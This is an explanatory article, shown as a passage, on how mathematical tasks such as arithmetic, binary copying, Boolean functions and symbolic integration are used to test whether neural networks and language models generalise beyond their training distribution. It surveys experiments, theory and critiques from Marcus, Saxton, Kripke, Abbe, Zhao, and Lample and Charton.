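# Mathematics as a test of whether deep learning models generalise reasoning beyond their training data

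## Why mathematics is used to test generalisation

Generalisation is a trained machine learning model's ability to solve problems that were absent from its training examples. Researchers often study it through mathematics, where the central difficulty appears even in addition. A network that adds thousands of pairs of numbers correctly may have learned to add, or it may have learned only those pairs and others close to them. Testing it on more pairs of the same kind will not show which it has learned.

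*Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) trained several networks to add pairs of numbers between 500 and 1,500, then tested them on pairs in which at least one number fell outside that range. A transformer, the design behind current language models, did best. It got many of the new pairs right, but only when the sum fell between 1,000 and 3,000, the smallest and largest sums in its training data. Training had never rewarded it for producing a number outside those limits. The transformer had generalised beyond its training pairs, but what it had learned was much narrower than addition.

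### The models under test

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The network takes in numbers, passes them through the layers and outputs an answer. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times, so nobody writes the rule for getting from input to answer. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. A network's rule, if it has one, is spread across millions or billions of weights, so researchers can't simply read it as they could in a hand-written program. They have to infer it, usually from the network's behaviour.

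A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or single characters. It has a fixed number of layers, and in each one an operation called attention determines how much each token draws on the others. Mathematics fits this format when both the problem and its solution are written as token sequences. *Int2Int* (2025), a software framework for experiments with transformers on mathematics, treats solving a problem as translating the problem sequence into the answer sequence.

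Some networks in this field are small and learn a single task from scratch. Others are large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that no one has to label this material, because the text itself supplies the right answer to every prediction. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which in mathematics are usually problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that score well. Mathematics suits RL because a program can often score an attempt by checking the answer.

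A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It is usually called a scratchpad when the experimenter prescribes the format. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a model can use more computation on a hard problem than its fixed layers would otherwise allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to later training stages and to extra computation at the time of use. It notes that systems of this type solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025.

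### What mathematics offers

The rule for addition determines the correct output for every input, including inputs that nobody has ever tried. The claim that a network has learned to add therefore implies that it will answer any sum correctly, and one failure on a forty-digit sum counts against it. For most tasks that networks perform, such as translation, no one can state the rule that the network should have learned.

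A computer can also generate unlimited problems, which lets the experimenter control what the model has seen. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, contrast this with ordinary benchmarks, where people label the data with varying care and test questions may have leaked into the training set. Their networks learned a function built from repeated tripling and halving of whole numbers. They trained on about 300 million examples out of 500 billion possible inputs, so almost all the test questions were new. Because the problems had exact answers, the mistakes were also easier to interpret than errors in translation or image labelling usually are. Many wrong outputs were exactly two, four or eight times the right one, which meant that the network had done the arithmetic correctly but stopped halving too soon.

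Mathematics also lets the experimenter control difficulty. They can lengthen the numbers, add more of them, or nest one operation inside another, and change nothing else. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, add that mathematical procedures recur inside one another. Addition is a step in both multiplying numbers and adding polynomials, and it obeys the same rules in each. A network that has learned addition as a procedure should be able to use it wherever it is needed, while one that has only learned what addition problems look like may have to learn each new use separately.

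The weakness of mathematics as a test is that a model can reach the right answer without valid reasoning. It can guess, or assume without proof that a figure is symmetrical, and still score full marks. This problem is more serious in some branches of mathematics than in others, and each branch tests something slightly different.

Arithmetic has the simplest rules, and its difficulty is the easiest to control. Algebra adds symbols that stand for any number, so a model has to manipulate expressions without knowing their values. Many geometry problems combine text with a diagram, and a model needs both to solve them. Theorem proving requires a strategy over many steps and background knowledge as well as symbol manipulation, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022). It also allows a test to rule out lucky answers, because a computer can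 check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and reject unjustified shortcuts. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems, includes a set in Lean for this reason. Within each branch, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) groups problems into families that look different on the surface but can be solved with the same techniques, such as factorisation in algebra or congruent triangles in geometry. A test can then change the surface of a problem and keep the technique, or keep the surface and change the technique.

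### Marcus and the even numbers

The dispute behind these tests is older than the transformer. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised an objection to neural networks about how thoughts combine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection precise in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book about the neural networks of the 1990s. Marcus trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, so that 0010 should give 0010. All the training numbers were even, so in binary they ended in 0. People who see a few such examples expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network generally gave 1110.

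The cause lies in how training changes the weights. Under backpropagation, the standard algorithm, the change to a connection is in essence

Δw = η · δ · x,

where x is the activity of the unit that the connection comes from, δ is an error signal from the unit that it leads to, and η is the size of the step. The input unit for the last digit was 0 in every training example, so x was 0 and its connections never changed. At the other end, each output unit learns from its own error and from no other unit's. The unit for the last digit had a target of 0 every time and learned to produce 0. Whatever the network picked up about copying the first three digits had no route to the fourth.

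Marcus used the term "training space" for the region of possible inputs where the training examples cluster. He argued that networks of this type generalise well inside it but cannot extend a one-to-one rule, such as copying, beyond it. He contrasted this with operations over variables, as in algebra or a computer program, where f(x) = x applies to any x, familiar or not. He thought people had a similar ability from very early in life. In one of his experiments, infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga". They then paid longer attention to new sentences that broke the pattern, although every word in the test was new to them.

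Marcus's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests, as it applied to plain layered networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation. He accepted that networks can represent rules, and pointed out that one with a single unit for the whole number, and a weight of 1, will copy any number. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) showed that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, learn to copy features that never occurred in training. Transformers also share weights across positions, so the mechanism that produced 1110 does not carry over to them directly. Marcus maintains that his conclusion still applies to them. He argues that no training set covers all the cases that matter, and that language models without explicit variables remain unreliable beyond the part that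 it covers. Testing this claim about behaviour required a larger scale than four binary digits.

### The DeepMind mathematics dataset

Saxton and three colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a dataset of mathematics questions to test whether networks "algebraically generalize", borrowing Marcus's language. Later work followed the dataset's pattern. Its questions follow the British school curriculum up to age 16, with some additions, and cover arithmetic, algebra, calculus, probability and other topics that need no diagrams. A program generates them in 56 modules, one per type of question. A typical question is to find r, given that −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372. The program usually picks the answer first and works back to a question, because equations chosen at random rarely have tidy solutions. Some modules feed their results into others, so a question may be to find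 the larger of two numbers, one of which is the solution of an equation.

Each module came with 2 million training questions and two types of test. Interpolation tests used new questions of the same kind and range as the training questions. To limit repeats, Saxton and colleagues set the generator so that no test question had a probability above one in 100 million, which meant that at most 2% of test questions (2 million × 10⁻⁸) should have appeared in training. Extrapolation tests went beyond the training range in a chosen way, with bigger numbers, more numbers, longer expressions or larger samples. An answer was marked correct only if it matched the expected answer character for character.

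The transformer, with 30 million weights, got 76% of the interpolation questions and 50% of the extrapolation questions right. The best recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 58% and 43%. The gap between the transformer's two scores doesn't measure only lost ability, because the extrapolation average covers just 15 modules and a different mix of topics. The results for single modules are more informative. The transformer could add and subtract larger numbers than it had seen in training, but it failed completely at adding longer lists of numbers. For someone who keeps a running total, a longer list takes more steps but is no harder in kind, so the team suspected that the network had learned to combine all the terms at once, using a method that depended on how many there were.

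In a small experiment that became well known, the transformer and a recurrent network correctly computed 1 + 1 + … + 1 for up to six ones. They answered 6 for seven ones and gave other wrong values for longer sums. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, compared this to a computer program with a loop that could be trusted only for counts below seven. The comparison omits that the networks had trained on lists of up to ten numbers and could correctly add seven varied ones, some of them in the hundreds, so neither the number of terms nor their size explains the failure. Saxton's team had no good explanation, but guessed that the networks form partial sums and use differences between the terms to track their position, so that a row of identical terms causes errors.

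The team drew its broadest inference from mixed arithmetic. The transformer scored 90% or more on the module for adding and subtracting several numbers and on the one for multiplying and dividing several. When a module mixed all four operations and used parentheses, accuracy fell to around 50%. The size of the answers cannot explain the drop, because it followed the same distribution in all three modules. But a plain sum can be worked out more or less in parallel, while (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) requires the two inner values first. The team concluded that the networks did no algorithmic manipulation of values and had learned "relatively shallow tricks" that work on many modules.

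The drop is good evidence that intermediate values were the obstacle, but weaker evidence that the network had not learned the procedure at all. The transformer had to start its answer immediately after the question, with nowhere to write intermediate results, so it may have learned the rule but lacked enough computation to apply it. Guessing would not get half of such questions right, since the answer can be almost any number. In the same experiments, one of the recurrent networks improved when it had up to 16 extra processing steps before answering, which also suggests that computation was a limit. A chain of thought provides this kind of extra computation, but these 2019 models did not use one.

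The team also tested the transformer on 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. It got 14 right, a proportion equivalent to an E grade. It solved a pair of simultaneous equations but factorised y² − 10y + 16 as 1(y − 2)(y + 4) instead of (y − 2)(y − 8). The exam wording was unfamiliar to the model, and even punctuation could change its answer. It answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but 69 when the full stop was removed.

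These scores are old, and AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. But the first attempts to raise the scores still help show where the models failed. In *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag and colleagues (2019) altered the transformer to represent relations between symbols more explicitly, and it reached about 81% on interpolation but only 52% on extrapolation. A hybrid in *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) joined the same network to a library of exact symbolic routines and reached 89% on interpolation and 77% on extrapolation. Most of the gain was in extrapolation, as Marcus would have predicted.

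Increasing model size also helped. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes with the DeepMind generator at difficulty settings from 3 to 10, and tested them at settings up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems. But when a large and a small model had the same error on the training distribution (the range and mix of problems used in training), they did about equally well beyond it, so size improved extrapolation only by improving the fit to the training problems.

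Later studies still use this design. *OMEGA* (2025) gives every problem a complexity score, then trains models on problems below a cutoff and tests them on problems above it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tests small transformers on problems of the size they were trained on, then on larger problems, and finally gives the tasks to pretrained language models. Experimenters lose some of the control that made mathematics attractive when they use pretrained models, because developers seldom publish their training data.

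## What counts as outside the training distribution

Saxton's team separated interpolation from extrapolation by hand, which works only for someone who controls the problem generator. A more general approach draws the training and test problems from two probability distributions and compares a model's average error on each. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions.

### Training risk and test risk

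A loss function ℓ scores each answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a model f is its average loss over a distribution. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, write the training risk and the test risk as

R_train(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from D_train

R_test(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from D_test

where x is a problem, y is its correct solution and E stands for the average over the distribution. Developers can't observe R_train directly. They see the average loss on the n examples they trained on, written R̂_train, and a network that memorises those examples can bring R̂_train to zero while R_train stays high. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, count a model as generalising out of distribution if its test risk stays comparable to its training risk.

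How much a low training risk guarantees depends on each distribution's support, the set of problems it gives a probability above zero.

If D_test equals D_train, the test consists of new samples from the same source, and the two risks are equal by definition. The DeepMind interpolation tests were of this type.

The test may instead draw on the same problems as training but in different proportions. Suppose that one training question in 1,000 has a negative answer, and that half the test questions do. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of the training distribution could be wrong on every question with a negative answer, and would then fail half the test. It could not do worse, because if no problem is more than w times as likely in the test as in training, the error rates satisfy R_test ≤ w · R_train, and here w is 500. For a given w, a low enough R_train therefore keeps R_test low.

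No such limit exists for inputs outside the support. Marcus's network trained only on even numbers, so the training distribution gave odd numbers zero probability, and no finite w relates the two risks. The network's training risk would have been the same whether it copied every odd number correctly or none of them.

In practice the boundary is less sharp. If a generator produces a certain kind of sum once in a trillion draws, that kind is inside the support of the distribution, but a training set of a million examples will almost certainly not contain one. Researchers therefore tend to call a problem out-of-distribution if problems of its kind were absent from the training data or very rare in it.

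### The axes of a shift

Mathematical tests move away from the training problems in at least six ways.

| What shifts | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Add two numbers between 100 and 499 | Add two numbers between 500 and 999 |
| Length | Sort lists of 8 numbers | Sort lists of 1,024 numbers from the same range |
| Depth | Evaluate expressions with two levels of brackets | Evaluate expressions with six levels |
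| Combination | Take a percentage, or convert a unit | Do both in one problem |
| Wording | Work out a farmer's income from eggs | Work out a laboratory's income from ceramics by the same formula |
| Strategy | Decide whether dominoes can cover a small board, by trying every layout | Decide it for a board so large that only a general argument will work |

It is hard to shift one property of a problem, such as the size of its numbers, without shifting others. Hashemi and colleagues distinguish a length test, in which the sequences get longer but the numbers stay within their training range, from a value test, in which the sequences keep their length but the numbers fall outside that range. This works because each number enters the model as a single quantity. A language model processes numbers as digits or groups of digits, so a much larger number is also a longer sequence, and column addition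 then needs more steps. Value, length and depth all shift together, and we cannot tell from a wrong answer which shift caused it.

Strategy differs from the other axes because the trained method may stop working altogether. A program can find out whether dominoes can cover a small board by trying every arrangement. On a huge board with two opposite corners missing, the practical way to show that they can't is to notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour.

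### Plus and quus

Along any of these axes, the training examples alone leave the answer to a new problem open. The best-known form of this argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses at length. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

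x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done agrees with both addition and quus. If they meant quus, the right answer is 5. The number 57 has no special role, since for any finite set of sums, infinitely many functions agree with addition on all of them and differ from it elsewhere.

Kripke's question was about meaning. His sceptic grants a person perfect memory and faultless reasoning, then asks what fact about them makes it true that they meant plus. An account of machine learning requires only the logical premise that many rules fit the same finite data, but two of the replies Kripke considered are also useful here.

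One reply is that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125. Kripke's sceptic responds by supposing that the alternative function departs from plus only at numbers too large for the person to have any disposition about. A trained network is easier to examine than a person because a researcher can enter 68 + 57 and see the output. This settles the matter for that input, but the sceptic's response still applies to inputs that nobody has tried or that are too long for the network to process.

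Another reply is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke did not think simplicity could settle what someone meant, but it could determine which function a learner acquires. If training reliably leads to the simplest function that fits the data, and addition counts as simpler than quus, the network will add. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one fitting function to another, and outside the support of the training distribution nothing else decides between them. But "simple" has many meanings, and the functions that are simple for a network need not be the ones a mathematician would call simple.

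Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, apply Kripke's quus example to the testing of language models. They argue that success on an out-of-distribution test can't establish that a model has learned the rule, because the test also covers only finitely many cases, and that some benchmarks labelled out-of-distribution may lie close to the training data. In numerical experiments by Naim and others, small transformers tolerated a slight shift from the training data but failed sharply as the shift grew. Both of the paper's arguments are sound, and they favour tests at many distances from the training data over a single test just past its boundary.

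Barman and colleagues also conclude that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use at all. This doesn't follow, because the argument shows that the data are consistent with quus, and only an experiment can show whether training leads models to learn it.

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, found that the same design could fail or succeed at adding much longer numbers than it was trained on, depending on the length of its training inputs. Their machine, which is not a transformer, combines a small trained controller with a memory built from cyclic counters. They trained it on binary addition and tested it on pairs of random 100-bit numbers. Machines trained on inputs of up to 10 symbols could add at those lengths but got none of the 256 long sums right, and their accuracy on the higher bits was close to chance. He and Wu call this "a quus found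 by training". Machines trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols got between 99.2% and 100% of the long sums exactly right.

They also prove a theorem about when finite data are enough. If a learner's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count, then for any training length there is another learner that behaves identically on everything in training but differently on some longer input. If the decisions depend only on whether things are the same or different, plus a fixed number of internal states, the learner can encounter only finitely many situations, so it can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule fails on some input of finite length. A learner that is correct on all inputs up to the longest of those lengths must therefore be correct on every input its memory can hold.

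This does not refute the underdetermination argument, because the examples single out a rule only from among those the learner can follow. The design used by He and Wu excluded most forms of quus before training began. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) suggests symmetry as another way to narrow the choice of rules. It identifies symmetries of functions on lists and proposes that they could one day help networks generalise to longer lists.

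### The lowest-degree fit

Nobody can list all the functions that fit a realistic training set, so it is usually hard to say which one a network tends to learn. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, use a setting where it is possible to tell. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. They withhold one part of the possible inputs, train on all the others, and examine what the network computes on the withheld part. Because the training data is otherwise complete, errors on the withheld part can't come from an unlucky sample. They reflect which function the network tends to learn among those that fit the training data perfectly.

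Take the target x₁·x₂ and train only where x₁ = 1. On those inputs the target equals x₂, and so does every function of the form

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁) · Δ(x),

whatever Δ is, because 1 − x₁ is zero. Setting Δ to 0 gives the target, and setting it to x₂ gives x₂ alone.

Any function on such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the variables, and its degree is the number of variables in its longest product. The target has degree 2. Both x₂ and x₂ + 1 − x₁ fit and have degree 1, so Abbe and colleagues use a finer comparison. They square the weights, add the squares for each degree, and compare the totals from the highest degree down. At degree 1 the total is 1 for x₂ and 2 for x₂ + 1 − x₁, so x₂ is the lowest-degree fit. They show that there is always exactly one lowest-degree fit.

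Where x₁ = −1, the correct output is −x₂ but this fit gives x₂, so its sign is always wrong and its squared error is 4. A constant answer of 0 would have a squared error of 1. A person given the same examples would probably also choose x₂, since x₁ never varied and nothing suggested that it mattered. The mistake shows which function the network tends to learn when several fit the examples, but it is poor evidence that the network reasons badly.

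The lowest-degree fit does worse in another of their cases, where the target is the product of four inputs and the training strings contain at most one −1. The fit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3, which correctly gives 1 when there is no −1 and −1 when there is one. For four −1s it gives −7, but the right answer is 1. The number of −1s here is analogous to length. In general, for a product of k inputs and training strings with at most r negative inputs, the average squared error of the lowest-degree fit exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". With fifteen inputs and up to six −1s, a person would probably notice that each further −1 flips the sign. Measured by degree, however, that rule is the most complex one possible, because it requires the product of all fifteen inputs.

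The paper proves that some simple models have this preference. In a random features model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. If the target depends on a fixed number of inputs and the units meet a technical condition, the model approaches the lowest-degree fit as the number of units and then the number of inputs grow. This happens because random features contain only small components of long products, so a function that uses those products needs large weights, while training from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. The paper also proves the preference for diagonal linear networks and two-layer linear networks that start from small weights, with a further condition on the starting weights of the two-layer networks. The proofs for linear networks cover only linear targets, so they don't apply to the product x₁·x₂. An example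 of a linear target is x₁ + x₂, which the network learns as 1 + x₂ when x₁ is always 1.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every token can draw on every other, on three functions of 15 inputs. The transformers learned functions very close to the lowest-degree fit to the training data. Plain layered networks had a weaker bias towards low-degree functions and kept part of the higher-degree term.

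Transformers with causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, gave mixed results. GPT-style language models work this way. When the target was the product of the first two of 16 inputs, the first was always 1, and the network had no explicit information about position, it learned on average

0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂.

For x₁ = −1 this comes to −0.10x₂, which has the right sign but is almost zero. Most other placements of the two inputs again produced the lowest-degree fit, and adding position information reduced the share of the true product in this case to 0.17. The preference for the lowest-degree fit also weakened when the input contained few or no irrelevant variables. This tendency holds for certain networks under certain conditions and doesn't directly predict how a large language model will extrapolate.

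### Does distance from the training data bound reasoning?

Zhao and colleagues make a broader claim. They describe the effectiveness of chain-of-thought reasoning as "fundamentally bounded" by the discrepancy between the training data and the test questions. They measure this discrepancy by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set A:

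TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If the loss always lies between 0 and B, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B · TV(D_train, D_test) + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

The distance term is informative for small shifts. If a tenth of the test problems are of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest follow the training distribution, the distance is 0.1. With B = 1, the shift can then add at most 0.2 to the risk.

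Suppose that the support of the training distribution, A, does not overlap the support of the test distribution. Training problems fall in A with probability 1 and test problems with probability 0, so the distance is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 2B, but no loss can exceed B, so the theorem allows every result from a perfect score to complete failure. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss that is never negative, but without it the right-hand side is still at least B.

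Suppose two models are trained on sums of numbers below 57 and tested on sums of larger numbers, and one learns to compute plus while the other learns quus. Both have a training loss of zero and the same distance between training and test distributions, so the bound on test error is identical for both, even though the plus model gets every test question right and the quus model gets every one wrong. A high upper limit on the error therefore can't predict failure, although a low one can guarantee success.

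The theorem has another problem even without any shift. Its last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the model to be chosen independently of the n examples, but Zhao and colleagues apply it to the examples the model trained on. A lookup table that memorised those examples would have R̂_train = 0 and could still fail on nearly every new problem from the same distribution. The formula holds if R̂_train is calculated from examples that played no part in training.

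Total variation is also a poor measure of how different two sets of problems are. If training sums have five digits, test sums of six digits and of sixty digits are both at distance 1 from them. Removing the full stop from the end of every question also gives a distance of 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose graded measures for changes of task, length and format. They present their formula for length as a modelling assumption that suits their results. For new tasks, they derive an exponential fall in success by assuming that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, so the decline is already in the premises. Their case for a limit on reasoning depends on their experiments, in which small models failed on new combinations and lengths.

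### When the training data are most of the web

Outsiders don't know D_train for a large language model, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Publishing it would solve only part of the problem. A distribution that covers much of the web gives some small probability to almost any kind of school or university mathematics, so hardly any ordinary question is clearly outside its support. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) adds that there is no agreed way to measure a problem's distance from such data, and that most problems can be split into parts in a vast number of ways. A question may be new as a whole even though the model has memorised the answers to all its parts.

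Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. A close copy might be a translation, or the same problem with other names or numbers, so there is no exact line between contamination and ordinary practice. Contamination mainly casts doubt on high scores, since failure on a question the model may have seen still counts against the model. Researchers have three main ways to reduce this uncertainty.

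The most thorough method is to train a model from scratch on data that the experimenter generates. Zhao and colleagues did this with strings of letters and two operations, one that shifts each letter along the alphabet and one that rotates the string. They knew exactly which strings and combinations of operations were in each model's training data. But a model trained only on such data may fail where one with broad pretraining would succeed, because skills learned from other material might carry over. To partly address this, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on versions of the task that the models had at first answered at random. The random answers show that the task was new to these models, but not what related material was in their training data.

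Holding out problems by construction works with existing models. Koplow and colleagues generate a random Boolean function, which turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The function is a sum of terms, each a product of a few input bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The model receives the first g terms and a fresh batch of examples, and has to find the next term. It must use the known terms to cancel their effect on the examples, which would otherwise hide the next term. If each term used three of 20 bits, there would be 1,140 possible terms and about 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten, so a copy in the training data would be extremely unlikely. The value of g also gives an exact measure of depth.

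Without tools, the models' accuracy on the next term collapsed as g grew, but this didn't happen when they could write and run code. The functions were equally new in both conditions, so novelty alone can't explain the collapse. Koplow and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of carrying out a long computation token by token. Random construction makes the particular function new, but the techniques for solving it, such as cancelling known terms, may still be common in the training data.

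The third remedy is to use problems written after the training cutoff, the date at which the collection of training data ended. The annual olympiads supply such problems, which are much closer to real mathematics than random functions are. Data collected before the problems were written can't contain them, but a new competition problem may closely resemble an old one. The sets are also small, and each is a valid test only for models with an earlier cutoff. Later fine-tuning can move the cutoff without outsiders knowing.

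An open problem is a stronger test because there is no known solution to copy. Koplow and colleagues cite reported solutions to such problems as a sign that language models have some capacity to reason outside their training distribution. Their example is OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. The date of a solution shows that it is new as a whole, but judging how far its individual steps depart from known ones requires comparing them with the earlier literature.

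## Algebra: how the choice of training problems shapes what is learned

A distribution can also shift when the task and its rule stay the same and only the method of sampling problems changes. Algebra is useful for studying this because an experimenter can often build a problem either by choosing a question and solving it or by choosing an answer and working back to a question. The two methods produce different samples, and a network trained on one sample may fail on the other.

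### Three ways to make an integration problem

Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the original. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules and always works. Integration is much harder, and a full description of the standard algorithm takes more than 100 pages. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer to translate functions into their integrals. They represented each expression as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the tips. They then turned the tree into a sequence by writing each operation before the things it acts on. For example, 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets.

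They produced training pairs in three ways:

- **Forward.** The generator draws a random function and asks SymPy, a computer algebra program, to integrate it. For arccos x, the answer is x arccos x − √(1 − x²). If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function.
- **Backward.** The generator draws the answer and differentiates it. From sin(x²) it gets 2x cos(x²), and the problem is to get back to sin(x²).
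- **By parts.** If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. Take F = x and G = sin x, so that fG = sin x. If the training set already contains the integral of sin x, which is −cos x, the rule yields a new pair: the integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x.

Forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their solutions 50, while backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their solutions 21. The table gives accuracy on new problems when the model could propose 50 answers and succeeded if any was correct.

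| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Memorisation can't explain the high scores, since there were about 10³⁴ possible expressions and at most 80 million training examples. Yet a model that was almost perfect on long backward problems failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x.

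Lample and Charton attribute the failures to length. A model trained on backward problems learns that integration shortens expressions, which is usually false for forward problems. The good transfer from forward to by-parts problems fits this account, because problems in those two sets have similar lengths. Lample and Charton conclude that the apparent generalisation problem is really a consequence of how they generated the data. It is also a real failure to generalise, because the rules of integration are the same however a problem was generated, and a model that had learned them would have coped with either set. The sets differ in more than length, so these results can't show that length alone was responsible.

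The forward-trained model did integrate some functions that SymPy could not, although SymPy had supplied every solution in its training set.

### The comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton's network was trained on backward problems, which are long functions that happen to have short integrals. On 500 of these problems, it got 98.4% right with a single answer each, while Mathematica, a leading computer algebra system, got 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Few users of Mathematica ever need to integrate functions like these. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the claim that the network outperforms computer algebra systems "very much overstated".

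This objection narrows the claim but does not change the score. Mathematica did much better in another test, reported in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), where it solved 98.30% of problems, against 99.79% for a combination of eight networks. The time limit matters less. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) points out that the main comparison groups timeouts with wrong answers, but an appendix by Lample and Charton separates them. Even if Mathematica had solved every problem that timed out after three minutes, its score would have been 86.2%.

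Davis also gave examples that the network could not handle. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) looks complicated but always equals 1, so its integral is x. Charton confirmed to him that the system did not simplify problems first and would have failed on this one. This failure reflects a gap in the training data more than a limit on what networks can learn, and Davis suggested filling the gap by generating needlessly complicated versions of simple functions.

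A more serious difficulty is that most complicated functions have no integral that can be written in terms of ordinary functions. The network still produces an answer for these, whereas Mathematica returns none. Differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original function will usually expose the error, but it can be hard to decide whether two long expressions are equal.

These results do not show whether the network had learned to integrate the backward problems or had found some trace of how they were made. Davis suggested that the network might rely on the fixed order in which a differentiation program writes the factors of a derivative, but he did not test this. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) raises the further concern that many expressions in such datasets are so similar, apart from their coefficients, that a random split into training and test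 sets may not give an independent test.

### Small changes that break the integrator

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the published model trained on all three kinds of problem on simple functions with random coefficients from 1 to 100. The model's first answer was wrong for 28% of functions of the form a·cos(bx), whose integral is (a/b)·sin(bx). It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it gave sin(83x)/17. It was wrong on 46% of functions of the form a·x⁴², although it never failed on a·x. It failed 16% of the time when a problem it had solved was multiplied by a random whole number, and 85% of the time on sums of two powers of x that it could integrate separately.

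They also built a genetic algorithm to find failures automatically. It starts from a few seed problems, changes their numbers or operations at random, and keeps the changed problems that the model gets wrong. It then picks a varied selection of these as the next seeds. For example, it found that the model fails to integrate the constant −33. The integral is −33x, but the model's answer simplifies to −31x − 256. Because the algorithm searches for failures, its results show that failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. Some of the problems it found are also unfair tests of integration. For instance, the integral of sin(4x)/x needs a special function that was never in the training data.

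Letting the model propose 50 answers per problem eliminated failures on a·x⁴² and reduced those on a·cos(bx) to 11%. The model had failed because it assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers, not because the search procedure missed correct answers that the model rated most likely. In a test with 500 attempts per problem, when the list included a correct answer, it often ranked near the bottom, while the top-ranked answer had an average probability of about 0.92.

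Welleck and colleagues describe the coefficients as within the training distribution because 99.4% of the positive whole numbers in a sample of training data were between 1 and 100. That percentage doesn't show how often numbers like 83 occurred. The generators put only whole numbers from −5 to 5 into their random expressions, so larger ones had to arise from later calculation. Lack of practice with large coefficients may therefore explain many of the errors. Even so, the rule for dividing a by b is the same at 39 and at 83, and accuracy above 95% on the original tests had not revealed that the model applied the rule so unevenly.

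### Matrices that transfer and matrices that don't

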